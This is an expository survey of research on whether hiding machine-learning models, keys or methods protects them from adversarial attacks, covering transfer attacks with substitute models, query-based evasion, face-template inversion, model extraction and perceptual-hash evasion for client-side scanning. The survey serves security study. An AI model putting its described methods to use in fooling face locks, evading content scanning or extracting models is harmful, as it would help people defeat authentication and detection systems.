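Claude Shannon defined the *unicity distance* of a cipher as the amount of intercepted text an attacker needs before only one key fits it. Mao and Wu (2007), in *Unicity Distance of Robust Image Hashing*, applied the idea to image hashes that depend on a secret key. There, it is the number of image-hash pairs an attacker needs to determine the key or something equivalent to it. Mao and Wu studied two hashing schemes and found that an attacker could estimate the key with high accuracy once its owner had used it several dozen times.

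*Robust Image Hashing* (Venkatesan, Koon and colleagues, 2000) proposed a design that uses a key to choose rectangles in the image and computes the hash from their contents. An attacker who knows the method lacks only the rectangles' positions. *A Robust Image Hashing with Enhanced Randomness by using Random Walk* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes how Mao and Wu's search finds them. The search starts with 96 candidate rectangles and computes the hash values each would have produced for images whose real hash values the attacker knows. It keeps the candidate whose values correlate best with the real ones, then tries 12 small adjustments at a time and keeps any that improve the correlation. About 40 image-hash pairs were enough to identify the right rectangle.

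A wrong rectangle may fit the known hashes of one or two images by luck, but it is unlikely to fit those of 40 images. The search is also quick, because a rectangle that mostly overlaps the right one gives mostly the right values, so the correlation rises as the guess improves.

Huang and colleagues tried to stop the search by replacing the rectangles with irregular zigzag blocks. The number of possible rectangles grows roughly with the square of a block's area, while the number of zigzag shapes grows exponentially. They conclude that the existing search becomes infeasible and that the unicity distance must be very large.

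The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because unicity distance measures how much evidence is needed to single out one key, not how hard it is to find that key. There may also be a better method than trying shapes. Their hash uses the average brightness of each block, which is a linear function of the pixels, like the score in the 128-input example. An attacker with exact averages from enough varied images could solve for the pixels in each block without guessing its shape. Huang and colleagues reduce each average to three bits, which makes this harder, but every hash still reveals some information.

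Koval and colleagues measured this kind of leak for hashes based on *random projection*, in which the system multiplies the content by secret random numbers, adds up the results and keeps a bit that depends on the total. They start from Shannon's formula

H(K | hash) = H(K) − I(K; hash)

Here, H(K) is the attacker's initial uncertainty about the key K, and I is the amount the hash reveals about it. The leak per secret number shrinks as more values are combined into each hash bit. If each bit combines P values of equal size, Koval and colleagues' bound comes to about 0.54/P bits per secret number. With P = 1,000, a hash bit reveals at most about 0.0005 bits about any one secret number. The leak never reaches zero, and they conclude that these hashes are not provably secure.

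Mao and Wu propose avoiding key reuse by randomising how the key is set up each time. This suits a system that checks one image against one record, but a content matcher with a million references under a million different keys would have to compute a million fingerprints for every upload.

These results concern hand-designed functions with a key, and they assume that the attacker sees real hashes. A licensee who runs a hash function on its own computers can see them, but someone uploading a video to YouTube can't. "Several dozen" is therefore not an estimate of how long a trained network would stay hidden from an attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers.

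### How many queries an attack needs

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study how many yes-or-no answers an attacker needs to fool a model, whether or not the attacker recovers it. Their gray-box attacker has unlimited computing power and unusually good information. It knows the task, the correct answers and the training algorithm, but not the training data or any random choices made during training.

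The attacker submits queries and then commits to a plan that specifies how to alter each possible input by no more than ε. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack could. The *query complexity* is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker succeeds for 99% of the models that training might produce. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries, q, must satisfy

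q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

where κ is the permitted chance of failure, here 1%, and s is the largest share of possible models that any single plan can defeat.

The proof treats the attack as a flowchart. Each answer sends the attacker down one of two branches, so after q answers there are at most 2^q endpoints, each with its own plan. No plan works on more than a share s of the models, so together the plans work on a share of at most 2^q × s. That product must be at least 1 − κ, and rearranging gives the bound. Głuch and Urbanke use entropy for the last step, but this simpler count gives the same result.

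If the best plan defeats one in a million of the possible models, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If it defeats half of the models, the theorem guarantees only one query. To guarantee the 2,560 queries of the linear example, the designer would have to know that no plan works on more than about one in 2²⁵⁶⁰ of the possible models.

The quantity s is also the success rate of the best attack that makes no queries. So the bound is useful only when attacks prepared without access to the hidden model nearly always fail.

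Głuch and Urbanke show how much the type of model matters, using data that lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. A *nearest-neighbour* classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. The number of queries needed to fool it grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Its boundary bends separately around each group of examples, so an answer from one end gives almost no information about the other. A straight-line classifier for the same data can be fooled with two bisections, however many examples it was trained on, because an answer from one end of the line also gives information about the other end. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that neural networks may also be far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers in this respect.

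Their neural network example uses points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They analyse a simple network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, and they expect about d² queries to be enough to attack it. For a simplified version, they prove that the attacker needs at least a number of queries proportional to d. With 500 dimensions, and ignoring constant factors, the proven minimum is 500 queries and the number they expect to be enough is 250,000.

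A further theorem links secrecy to accuracy. If a model has error rate δ, and a white-box attacker can raise its error rate to η, then

q ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ))

The constant C limits how often different training runs fail on the same input, because no input near the data may fool more than a share Cδ of the possible models. Głuch and Urbanke cite an experiment on the 500-dimensional spheres in which the estimated error was about 10⁻²⁰, yet small changes could fool the network on about half of the inputs. Even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee only 64 queries for such a model. If some input fooled half of all trained models, Cδ would be at least 1/2 and the guarantee would disappear.

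These results all give the minimum number of queries, and a real attacker with limited computing power may need many more. Most of the proofs also concern artificial data and measure errors over a whole population of inputs. Matching one person's face is a different problem, and Głuch and Urbanke leave attacks on a single chosen input for separate study.

### Hidden weights and a public task

Hiding a model's weights doesn't hide the task it performs. Anyone can collect photos of faces or copies of songs and train another model to match them. The two models will have different weights, but they may make some of the same errors. An attacker can look for those errors in their own model without submitting anything to the hidden one.

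Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, recount an early conjecture about this. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues suggested that if two models are both accurate and both easy to fool, adversarial examples made for one will fool the other. They also showed that this isn't true in general and depends on the models being of the same class. Głuch and colleagues argue that it depends on how much computing power the attacker and defender have, and they prove a theorem about tasks instead of particular models. For every classification task that a learner can solve to a low error rate ε, at least one of three things exists:

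- A *watermark* is a set of test inputs that a trainer prepares along with a model. Someone who receives the model, but has much less computing power than the trainer, gets too many of them wrong and can't tell them from ordinary inputs. Someone with as much computing power as the trainer can answer them well, so a trainer could use the inputs to recognise copies of the model.
- An *adversarial defence* is a model together with a way of detecting attacks. The attacker receives the whole model and sends inputs. The defender must either keep the error rate at or below 7ε or raise an alarm, and must not raise alarms over ordinary inputs.
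- A *transferable attack* produces inputs that look ordinary but push the error rate of every defender with a given amount of computing power above 2ε. The attacker never receives the defender's model.

An adversarial defence works even when the attacker has the weights, so hiding them adds nothing against the attackers it covers. Hiding the weights also doesn't help the defenders covered by a transferable attack, because the attack works without them. Secrecy could still make a difference when the task has only a watermark, or when the attacker has too much computing power for the defence but can't carry out a transferable attack. The theorem isn't about hidden weights, so it doesn't show that secrecy works in these cases.

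The defence is guaranteed only against attackers with much less computing power than the defender. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender needs about T² operations against an attacker who can perform T, so an attacker capable of a million operations would call for a defender capable of a million million. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences as often impractical because of the computing they require.

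The proof uses a game in which Alice trains a model and prepares test inputs for a watermark. Bob receives the model and tries either to answer the inputs correctly or to detect that they are a test. Each player has a huge but finite number of strategies, so the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

If Bob does well at the equilibrium, he can turn his strategy into a defence. He trains his own model and gives it to the attacker. When inputs arrive, he answers them with the model and again with his equilibrium strategy, and raises an alarm if the strategy detects a test or the two sets of answers differ too often. If Alice does well instead, she has a watermark if someone with computing power equal to hers could answer her inputs, and a transferable attack if even they would fail.

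Głuch and colleagues also construct a task that has a transferable attack. The learner must decide which side of a hidden line a point on a circle lies on. Half of the points are encrypted in a form that allows calculation without decryption. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point very close to it and encrypts that point. The defender can't see that the point is hard to classify. With ε at 1%, a defender with about 100 times the attacker's computing power would still err about 5% of the time, above the 2% in the definition.

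This task is artificial, and it departs slightly from the main theorem because an encrypted question has many valid answers. Głuch and colleagues show that any task with a transferable attack must have some of the computational hardness that cryptography depends on. They also prove that a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, when the possible rules have a bounded *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For the linear rule with 128 inputs, this number is 129, so a defender could in principle publish the weights and still meet their definition of a defence.

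The theorem doesn't establish which option exists for face recognition or song matching. Its attacks also have to meet a stricter standard than many real ones, because a face lock without a good detector may accept an input that looks nothing like an ordinary face. Experiments are needed to find out how far real models share errors.

### Secret keys and fresh randomness

A random key has an advantage over trained weights because it is unrelated to the task that training pushes every model towards. Collecting more photos of faces therefore doesn't help an attacker guess it. In Głuch and Urbanke's bound, adding a key can reduce s, the share of possible systems that one prepared attack defeats.

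Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier. It at most doubles the error rate, but its guarantee is weak. If the two classes are a distance ε apart in d dimensions, the number of queries it is guaranteed to withstand against changes of size ε′ is proportional to ε/(√d × ε′). For a 256 by 256 pixel greyscale picture, √d is 256. Ignoring the constant factor, a guarantee of 100 queries would cover only changes smaller than 1/25,600 of the distance between the classes.

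A more recent proposal, *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), relies on a detector with a fixed vector of secret bits. Its attacker knows the classifier and the detector's design but not the bits, and so prepares adversarial examples that account for several ways the defender might have drawn them. This is a sensible test, because the 2ᴰ possible values of a D-bit vector offer little protection if one example works for most of them. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing with the same kind of averaging. A fixed vector also carries the risk that Mao and Wu found with reused keys, because an attacker who sees the detector's decisions may be able to narrow down the bits over time.

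Another approach is to let the defender draw fresh samples each time it receives an input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs a task from encrypted data and unforgeable digital signatures. On this task, an attacker can defeat every ordinary defence that learns from a limited number of samples, but a defence that draws fresh ones can respond correctly. The advantage comes from the fresh samples, not from hiding the model. Because the task is constructed, like the encrypted circle, the result shows that such a defence can exist but not that a face lock could use it.

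A matcher can also add less fresh randomness than many other systems, because it has to compare each new output with a record it may have computed years ago. Any random change must keep a genuine match within the threshold τ, and an attacker can prepare an input that works for most changes that small.

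## Laboratory experiments with substitute models

An attacker who lacks a hidden model's weights can download or train a *substitute model* and use it to make adversarial examples. Researchers have measured how often these examples also fool the hidden model.

### How a transfer attack works

The attacker starts with a substitute model that does the same job as the target. They have its weights, so they can use its gradient to make an adversarial example on their own computer. They submit the example to the hidden system only after finishing it, and the system may accept it on the first attempt.

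To attack a face lock, an attacker could use a substitute for the model that Wang and colleagues' attack requires, and prepare the altered face without any answer from the phone. A limit on failed attempts doesn't slow this preparation, and a server that monitors for suspicious series of queries receives none while it is under way. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) date the first demonstration of transfer to 2016.

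Whether an example transfers depends largely on how closely the two models' gradients point the same way. Close to the original input, both models behave roughly like linear ones. Suppose a white-box attacker needs an alteration of length δ to cross the hidden model's boundary. An attacker who follows the substitute's gradient instead, at an angle θ to the hidden model's, needs a length of about

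δ / cos θ

If cos θ is 0.25, the alteration has to be four times as large, so attackers who can make larger alterations succeed more often. Two unrelated directions in a picture of 10,000 pixels would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the alteration would have to be 100 times as large. Transfer works because models that learn the same task usually have gradients that are more closely aligned than that.

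Using several substitutes at once also helps the attacker. Part of each model's gradient is shared with other models and part is specific to that model, and averaging over several models tends to cancel the specific parts. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that attack success rose with the number of substitutes, and reported a success rate above 90% against GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret.

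In one comparison in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack succeeded 40.6% of the time with three substitutes and 45.2% with four, averaged across eight targets. The choice of target mattered more. With four substitutes, the attack fooled two convolutional networks about 78% of the time, but it fooled two vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of patches, only 30% and 34% of the time.

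The attacker's goal also makes a large difference. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes transfer as easy when the attacker will accept any wrong answer, with success rates of up to 87.9% on some models. To force one chosen answer, the paper's method needed 20 substitute models and, on average, about three queries to the target. Earlier comparable methods needed at least 30 times as many queries.

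### One defence at several levels of knowledge

To measure the value of secrecy directly, an experiment can keep the defence fixed and change only what the attacker knows. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* did this in 2019 with SHIELD, a defence for image classifiers. SHIELD compresses each block of a picture at a randomly chosen JPEG level, which tends to remove small alterations, and then takes a vote among four networks.

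The researchers attacked 1,000 photos, changing each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. For each photo, they tried to force the answer to which the attacked model assigned the lowest probability. They also counted how often SHIELD still gave the correct answer.

| What the attacker has | Attacker's chosen answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% |
| The architecture only | 0% | 38.1% |
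| The architecture and the full defence, but no weights | 0% | 21.4% to 30.3% |
| Everything, including the weights | 64.3% | 1.7% |

Without the weights, the attackers caused many errors but never the specific error they wanted. Secrecy therefore appeared to stop false matches completely but prevent only some evasion. The range in the third row depends on how many substitutes the attackers trained. With one substitute, they reduced SHIELD's accuracy to 30.3%, and with four, to 21.4%. An attacker who obtained one of SHIELD's own four networks reduced it to 20.3%, so a partial leak helped about as much as training four substitutes.

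The 0% success rate comes from only 1,000 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which is 30 times the false match rate that NIST asks of face recognition. The researchers had also chosen the hardest target answer, and they expected attacks designed for transfer to do better.

Their attackers also trained their substitutes from scratch, not knowing that SHIELD's developers had trained all four networks from a single existing one. A gray-box attacker might know this, and could then start from the same network and probably get closer. When the researchers rebuilt SHIELD with four networks trained from scratch, the weights were less alike, and the success rate of the white-box attack fell from 64.3% to 48.9%.

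The study also found that SHIELD had partly relied on an unintended secret. The first author's adversarial images fooled another version with the same networks but failed against SHIELD's public code. The public code cropped each picture before classifying it, a step left over from training that the original attacks had not taken into account. When he switched off the cropping, the images worked. Cropping had contributed significantly to the robustness that SHIELD's developers first reported, but an attacker who knew about it could include it in their calculations.

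### Hiding the method instead of the weights

A more recent comparison comes from *Erasing the Invisible*, a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants tried to remove invisible watermarks, hidden signals that identify where an image came from. In one track they knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the other they knew neither.

Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, report that their team won both tracks, each with 300 images. A detector still found 3.7% of the watermarks (about 11 images) when the team knew the watermarking method and 4.3% (about 13) when it didn't. The third-placed teams left fewer watermarks in the track without this information (8.7%) than in the track with it (12.7%).

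Hiding the method seems to have given the watermarks very little protection. The comparison is less controlled than the SHIELD study, because each track had its own images and the watermarking methods may have differed in strength. Entrants could also check their results on a leaderboard five times a day. Neither track revealed the secret settings, so the contest doesn't measure how much hiding them helps.

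### PubDef: training against public substitutes

If hidden weights force an attacker to rely on substitute models, a defender can try to make those substitutes less useful. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to do this. They argue that a company can stop white-box attacks by keeping its weights secret and limit query attacks by capping and monitoring queries. Neither measure stops attacks transferred from models that anyone can download, so PubDef trains a model to resist only those attacks.

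The attacker in these experiments can use every public model for the task and submit finished inputs to the secret model. The attacker can't train or adjust a model, or learn from a long series of answers. This leaves a finite list of options, each pairing one public model with one attack method. The experiments used 24 public models and 11 methods, or 264 pairs.

Sitawarin and colleagues first treated the problem as a game. The defender trains four models, each against attacks from a different public model, and chooses among the four at random. If both sides play as well as possible, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single model trained against all four public models does much better, with an accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3% depending on which one the attacker uses. PubDef therefore trains one model to minimise

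L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y)

where L measures the error, y is the correct answer and x′ is an altered copy of x made on a public model.

*Adversarial training*, the standard defence against white-box attackers, uses a similar formula but keeps recalculating x′ from the model it is training as the weights change. PubDef's altered pictures don't depend on those weights, so the defender can prepare them all before training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that, for 50 rounds of training, PubDef needs about half as much computation as adversarial training.

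The defender needed attacks from only four of the 24 models, one from each of these groups: ordinary models, models trained to cope with noise and blur, and two groups of adversarially trained models that differ in how alterations are measured. Only three of the groups were available for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The table gives accuracy on normal pictures, then accuracy under the most successful of the 264 attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photos in 1,000 classes.

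| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

The first row shows that secrecy alone does little against evasion. The attacker never saw the undefended models' weights, but still reduced their accuracy to zero by using a public substitute. PubDef restores much of the lost accuracy. It lowers accuracy on normal pictures by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 17 for adversarial training, which may make it practical for a company that couldn't accept the larger drop.

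PubDef also resisted attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the most effective of the other 260. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks resemble one another more than people had assumed. As some evidence for this, they found that alterations had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24 within each adversarially trained group, compared with 0.04 among ordinary models.

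These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that the weights stay secret. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave an attacker PubDef's weights, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A company that used PubDef would gain real protection from secrecy, but would lose all of it if the weights leaked.

PubDef is also weak against query attacks. After 1,000 queries that returned scores, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8%, but lowered its accuracy on normal pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of its advantage over adversarial training on those pictures.

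The public models may change too. When Sitawarin and colleagues left the noise-and-blur group out of training, accuracy under the best attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9%. A new kind of public model released after the defender finished training might have a similar effect.

The attacker might also train a private substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined, well-funded attacker could get around PubDef this way, but they did not measure how well it would work. A gray-box attacker could follow the published PubDef recipe to train a substitute much closer to the hidden model than any public one. Among attackers who lack the weights, the 88.6% figure therefore applies only to those with little skill or money.

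### Transfer between face recognition models

SHIELD and PubDef protect classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A face lock measures distances instead. There is reason to think that specific false matches transfer more easily between face models than specific wrong answers did to SHIELD.

*Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) compared ten face recognition models that differed in training data, architecture or training method. When the same model processed both photos, it accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average, at a false match rate of 1 in 100. The researchers then took one list of numbers from each of two models and converted one list with a *linear map*, a fixed table of multiplications and additions. The acceptance rate fell only to 95%, or to 91% when they allowed only a rotation.

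A rotation changes every number in a template but keeps the distance between any two templates the same. So if two models differ mainly by a rotation, faces that are close together in one are also close together in the other. This may hold less well for adversarial examples, which are unusual inputs, than for ordinary photos. Even so, if an attacker alters a face to be close to the victim's in a substitute model, there is a fair chance that it will also be close in the hidden model.

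*Adv-TGD* (2026) and *DiffAttack* (2026) both treat one face recognition model as hidden and use three others as substitutes to attack it. For example, *DiffAttack* attacks MobileFace using FaceNet and two other models. The aim is to make a picture that looks like one person to a human viewer but that the hidden model matches to another person. Both studies use image generators to make the changes, so the result can look like a natural face instead of a photo with added noise.

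The thresholds in such studies can be much looser than a phone's. In *Adv-TGD*, unaltered photos already matched the target person 4.31% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time with MobileFace on one set of photos. Success rates from this test would probably be lower against a face lock strict enough to meet NIST's guidance.

Transfer also works for evasion, including in front of a real camera. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues designed a grey pattern to wear on the forehead that stops a system from recognising the wearer. They adjusted it using about 10,000 similarity scores from one model, ArcFace, and it also worked against FaceNet, which they had not used in the design. Because all the queries went to the substitute, a query limit on the hidden model would not have prevented them. *Non-Adaptive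 Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) likewise found that faces generated to fool one model kept enough of their effect to work on another.

Research models share public training photos and published designs. Commercial systems, which researchers have attacked separately, may have less in common with these models. A substitute for Face ID would need training on infrared images and depth maps, which are much harder to collect than ordinary photos. Content matchers lack this advantage because attackers can easily collect songs and films.

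### Stolen templates and the missing encoder

The similarity between models also weakens the protection that secrecy might give a stolen database of templates. Keeping the *encoder*, the model that produced the templates, secret is supposed to prevent a thief from telling whose faces they describe or what those people look like.

The strongest general result concerns text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage the way a template represents a face. The attacker in this study has a large collection of embeddings from an unknown encoder but can't submit anything to it. The attacker also has a different, known encoder and knows that the hidden documents are English text, but has no document with embeddings from both encoders.

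The method, called vec2vec, trains a network to translate the stolen embeddings into the known encoder's format. A second network learns to distinguish the translations from genuine embeddings, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. A translation could pass this test and still attach the wrong meaning to each item, so vec2vec also requires that translating an embedding there and back returns the original, and that similar items stay similar. When Jha and colleagues removed either requirement, the translations almost never matched the right document.

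With both in place, they tested every pairing of five text encoders. Out of 8,192 candidates, the correct embedding was the closest to the translated one between 82% and 100% of the time. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a follow-up that uses linear maps, describes the underlying idea. The similarity between "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" comes from what the sentences mean, so it should depend little on which model measures it. The pattern of similarities across many items then shows how to match the two collections of embeddings.

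The results were worse on unfamiliar material. For medical records, the translator chose the right candidate as little as 1% of the time for some pairs of encoders. For CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, the rate ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of stolen data. In one test, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the unknown encoder and 81% with 50,000, but 1% with 10,000. A company that stores all its customers' templates in one place could lose enough for this method in a single theft.

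Jha and colleagues did not test faces, but earlier work had already shown that face encoders are alike. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020) found linear maps between networks trained on entirely different people. An attacker can now do more with such a map because public models can turn embeddings into descriptions and pictures.

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, used a linear map to convert face templates into the format of public image models. Calculating the map took a few seconds on an ordinary processor. In one experiment, they calculated it from 3,500 photos of 350 people and tested it on 150 other people. With the map, they could search templates using phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses", identify some well-known people by name and generate pictures from the templates. The pictures matched the original photos on 76%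 to 83% of seven traits, such as beard and glasses, compared with about 60% for unrelated faces.

Those pictures would not be much use for unlocking a phone. The face models gave two real photos of the same person an average similarity of about 0.5. Even pictures generated from the correct numbers for a photo, rather than converted ones, scored only 0.10 to 0.17, not far above the 0.08 for two different people.

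Building the map also requires photos for which the attacker has both the template and the public model's embedding. An attacker who can submit photos to the encoder and see the templates can easily collect both. Someone with only a stolen database can't, unless it includes names or pictures that link templates to known faces. Blocking outside queries to the encoder therefore still offers some protection against this attack.

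In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a method that needs no pairs of faces and templates from the hidden encoder. They trained a system to rebuild faces from the templates of five known encoders, then gave it templates from seven others. A face recognition system accepted the rebuilt faces as the original person an average of 40% more often than faces rebuilt by earlier methods. If this holds up, a thief could rebuild usable faces without knowing which encoder made the templates.

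This result calls for caution because, by Shen and colleagues' own classification, all seven of the new encoders belong to families represented among the five used in training, so none was truly unfamiliar. The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier findings. Rubab and colleagues note that comparing templates across different face models works no better than chance until someone applies a linear map. Two separately trained encoders can represent the same faces in arrangements that are rotated relative to each other, and a single template does not obviously reveal the rotation. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment, preferably with an encoder trained on private data, before a company could conclude that a secret encoder gives its stolen templates no protection.

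## Laboratory experiments with repeated queries

An attacker who can query a hidden system can use its answers to improve one adversarial example step by step, or to build a copy of the model and attack the copy. Neither method requires a substitute model prepared in advance. The number of queries needed depends on the method and on whether the system returns scores or only a decision.

### Improving one input

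In a *score-based* attack, the attacker uses scores to estimate the gradient that the hidden weights would have supplied. In the linear example, this took one query per pixel. NES, a common score-based method, changes all the pixels at once in random patterns. After n trials, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/σn) × [L(x + σu₁)u₁ + … + L(x + σuₙ)uₙ]

where each u is a random pattern, σ is the size of the change and L is computed from the score. Patterns that raise L count for more in the total. The attacker moves the picture a little way along the estimate and repeats the process.

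A *decision-based* attack needs only the model's final answer. The attacker usually starts from a picture that already gets the answer they want and moves it towards the original while keeping that answer. One such method, HopSkipJump, finds the boundary between the two answers by bisection, then tests small random changes around that point. Each result shows which side of the boundary a change leads to, and averaging many results gives a direction for the next step. According to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), the original decision-based attack needed more than 100,000 queries, and later methods reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

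In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks against undefended image classifiers, trying to force one chosen wrong answer within 100,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries for five of them.

| Attack | What the system returns | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 100%, 12,621 queries | 99%, 11,201 queries |
| ECO | Scores | 89%, 16,887 queries | 93%, 11,304 queries |
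| NES, adapted to decisions | Decision only | 89%, 67,126 queries | 20%, 63,492 queries |
| HopSkipJump | Decision only | 100%, 1,205 queries | 99%, 12,402 queries |
| SurFree | Decision only | 100%, 1,396 queries | 100%, 8,783 queries |

Without scores, NES needed more than five times as many queries and usually failed on ImageNet. But methods designed to use only the model's decisions did about as well as the score-based ones on ImageNet, and needed far fewer queries on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the methods limit the size of the change to the image in different ways. Even so, withholding scores seems to slow a good attacker much less than it did in the linear example, where it made the attack 20 times longer.

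Attackers who will accept any wrong answer need fewer queries. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, a decision-based method called RayS needed a median of 328 queries on ImageNet.

All these counts depend heavily on the settings. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report about 900 queries for NES on CIFAR-10 in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, one-fourteenth of the figure in the table. A designer who sets a query limit just below a published count would therefore have little margin for error.

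### Rebuilding a face from match scores

Face recognition researchers knew the danger of returning scores long before most of this work. In 2003, Andy Adler published *Sample Images Can Be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*. At the time, vendors claimed that nobody could turn a template back into a picture, so organisations treated templates as non-identifying data.

Adler started with a picture of a face and changed it slightly by adding an *eigenface*, a standard pattern of variation among faces. He submitted the result for comparison with the stored template and kept the change if the match score rose. After many rounds, the picture showed most of the enrolled person's essential features and had a high match score. Someone could use such a picture to recognise the person or to fool the system.

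The method needs neither the template nor the model's weights. Encrypting the template doesn't prevent the attack, because the system decrypts it to calculate each score. Adler showed a year later that even scores rounded to coarse steps could reveal enough to rebuild a face. A system that returns only success or failure, as Face ID does to apps, doesn't provide the gradually improving scores that his method follows. The decision-based attacks in the table show that withholding scores makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

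### Copying the model

The simplest way to copy a model is to submit inputs to it and train a substitute on its answers. The substitute behaves like the original but has different weights. Li and colleagues note that adversarial examples made on such copies can fool small models, but are much less effective against larger ones or when the attacker wants the model to give a specific answer.

Cryptographers have tried to recover the weights themselves. They mostly study networks built from *ReLU* neurons, which output zero until their input passes a certain level and then rise in a straight line. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, and its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds these points can work out the weights layer by layer. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov reported recovering a digit-reading network with 100,000 weights from about 3 million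 queries, or 30 per weight. Their method needed exact scores.

Researchers have since extended the approach to systems that return only decisions. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) credits a paper from earlier that year with showing that such an attack can run in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. It argues that this isn't always true, because some neurons are almost always on and so rarely produce a crease. A single such neuron can stop the attack until the attacker recovers its weights, and finding an input that makes it switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

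*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up the calculations needed to extract a model from its decisions by several orders of magnitude. It tested the method on fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and on LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s. Because the method removes a bottleneck in computation, it helps less when an attacker is short of queries.

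Two papers from September 2026 address attackers who don't know the architecture: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. A third, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), is about extracting whole networks from their decisions. Such work is another reason not to count a hidden architecture as protection.

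For now, attackers are unlikely to extract the weights of a large face recognition network from its answers. At 30 queries per weight, extracting ten million weights would take 300 million queries, all answered with exact scores. Forcing one chosen error took roughly 10,000 decisions from the model in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, so an attacker who only wants to fool the model has little reason to copy all of it. Someone who wants the weights may find it easier to take apart software that contains them.

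### Perceptual hashes with unlimited queries

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, compared attackers who know a hash function with attackers who can only query it. They were studying *client-side scanning*, in which a phone checks images against a list of known illegal ones before sending them in an encrypted message. Because the hash function would run on the user's phone, they assumed that an attacker could obtain unlimited hashes.

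The study used ordinary photos and five hash functions, including PDQ. The attacker had to evade a match while keeping the visible change small.

In the black-box attack, the attacker saw hashes but didn't know how the function worked. Jain and colleagues ran it on 10,000 photos for each function, and it failed only on one photo with one function. They also designed two white-box attacks on a calculation that PDQ and some other functions share. On 1,000 photos, these succeeded 98.4% and 62.2% of the time, while the black-box attack succeeded every time.

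The white-box attacks, which used full knowledge of the function, could find the smallest possible change, whereas the black-box attack usually needed a larger one. But in 96% of cases the black-box change was no more than twice the minimum. Hiding the function would therefore have given very little protection against evasion by someone who could still compute hashes. Jain and colleagues also doubt that secret settings inside the function would help, because the attacker would be querying the altered function.

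They contrast their study with earlier work by Dolhansky and Ferrer, who used full knowledge of hash functions to force false matches and concluded that the functions should stay secret. The findings are compatible, because false matches are harder to achieve than evasion, and secrecy may do more to prevent false matches than to prevent evasion.

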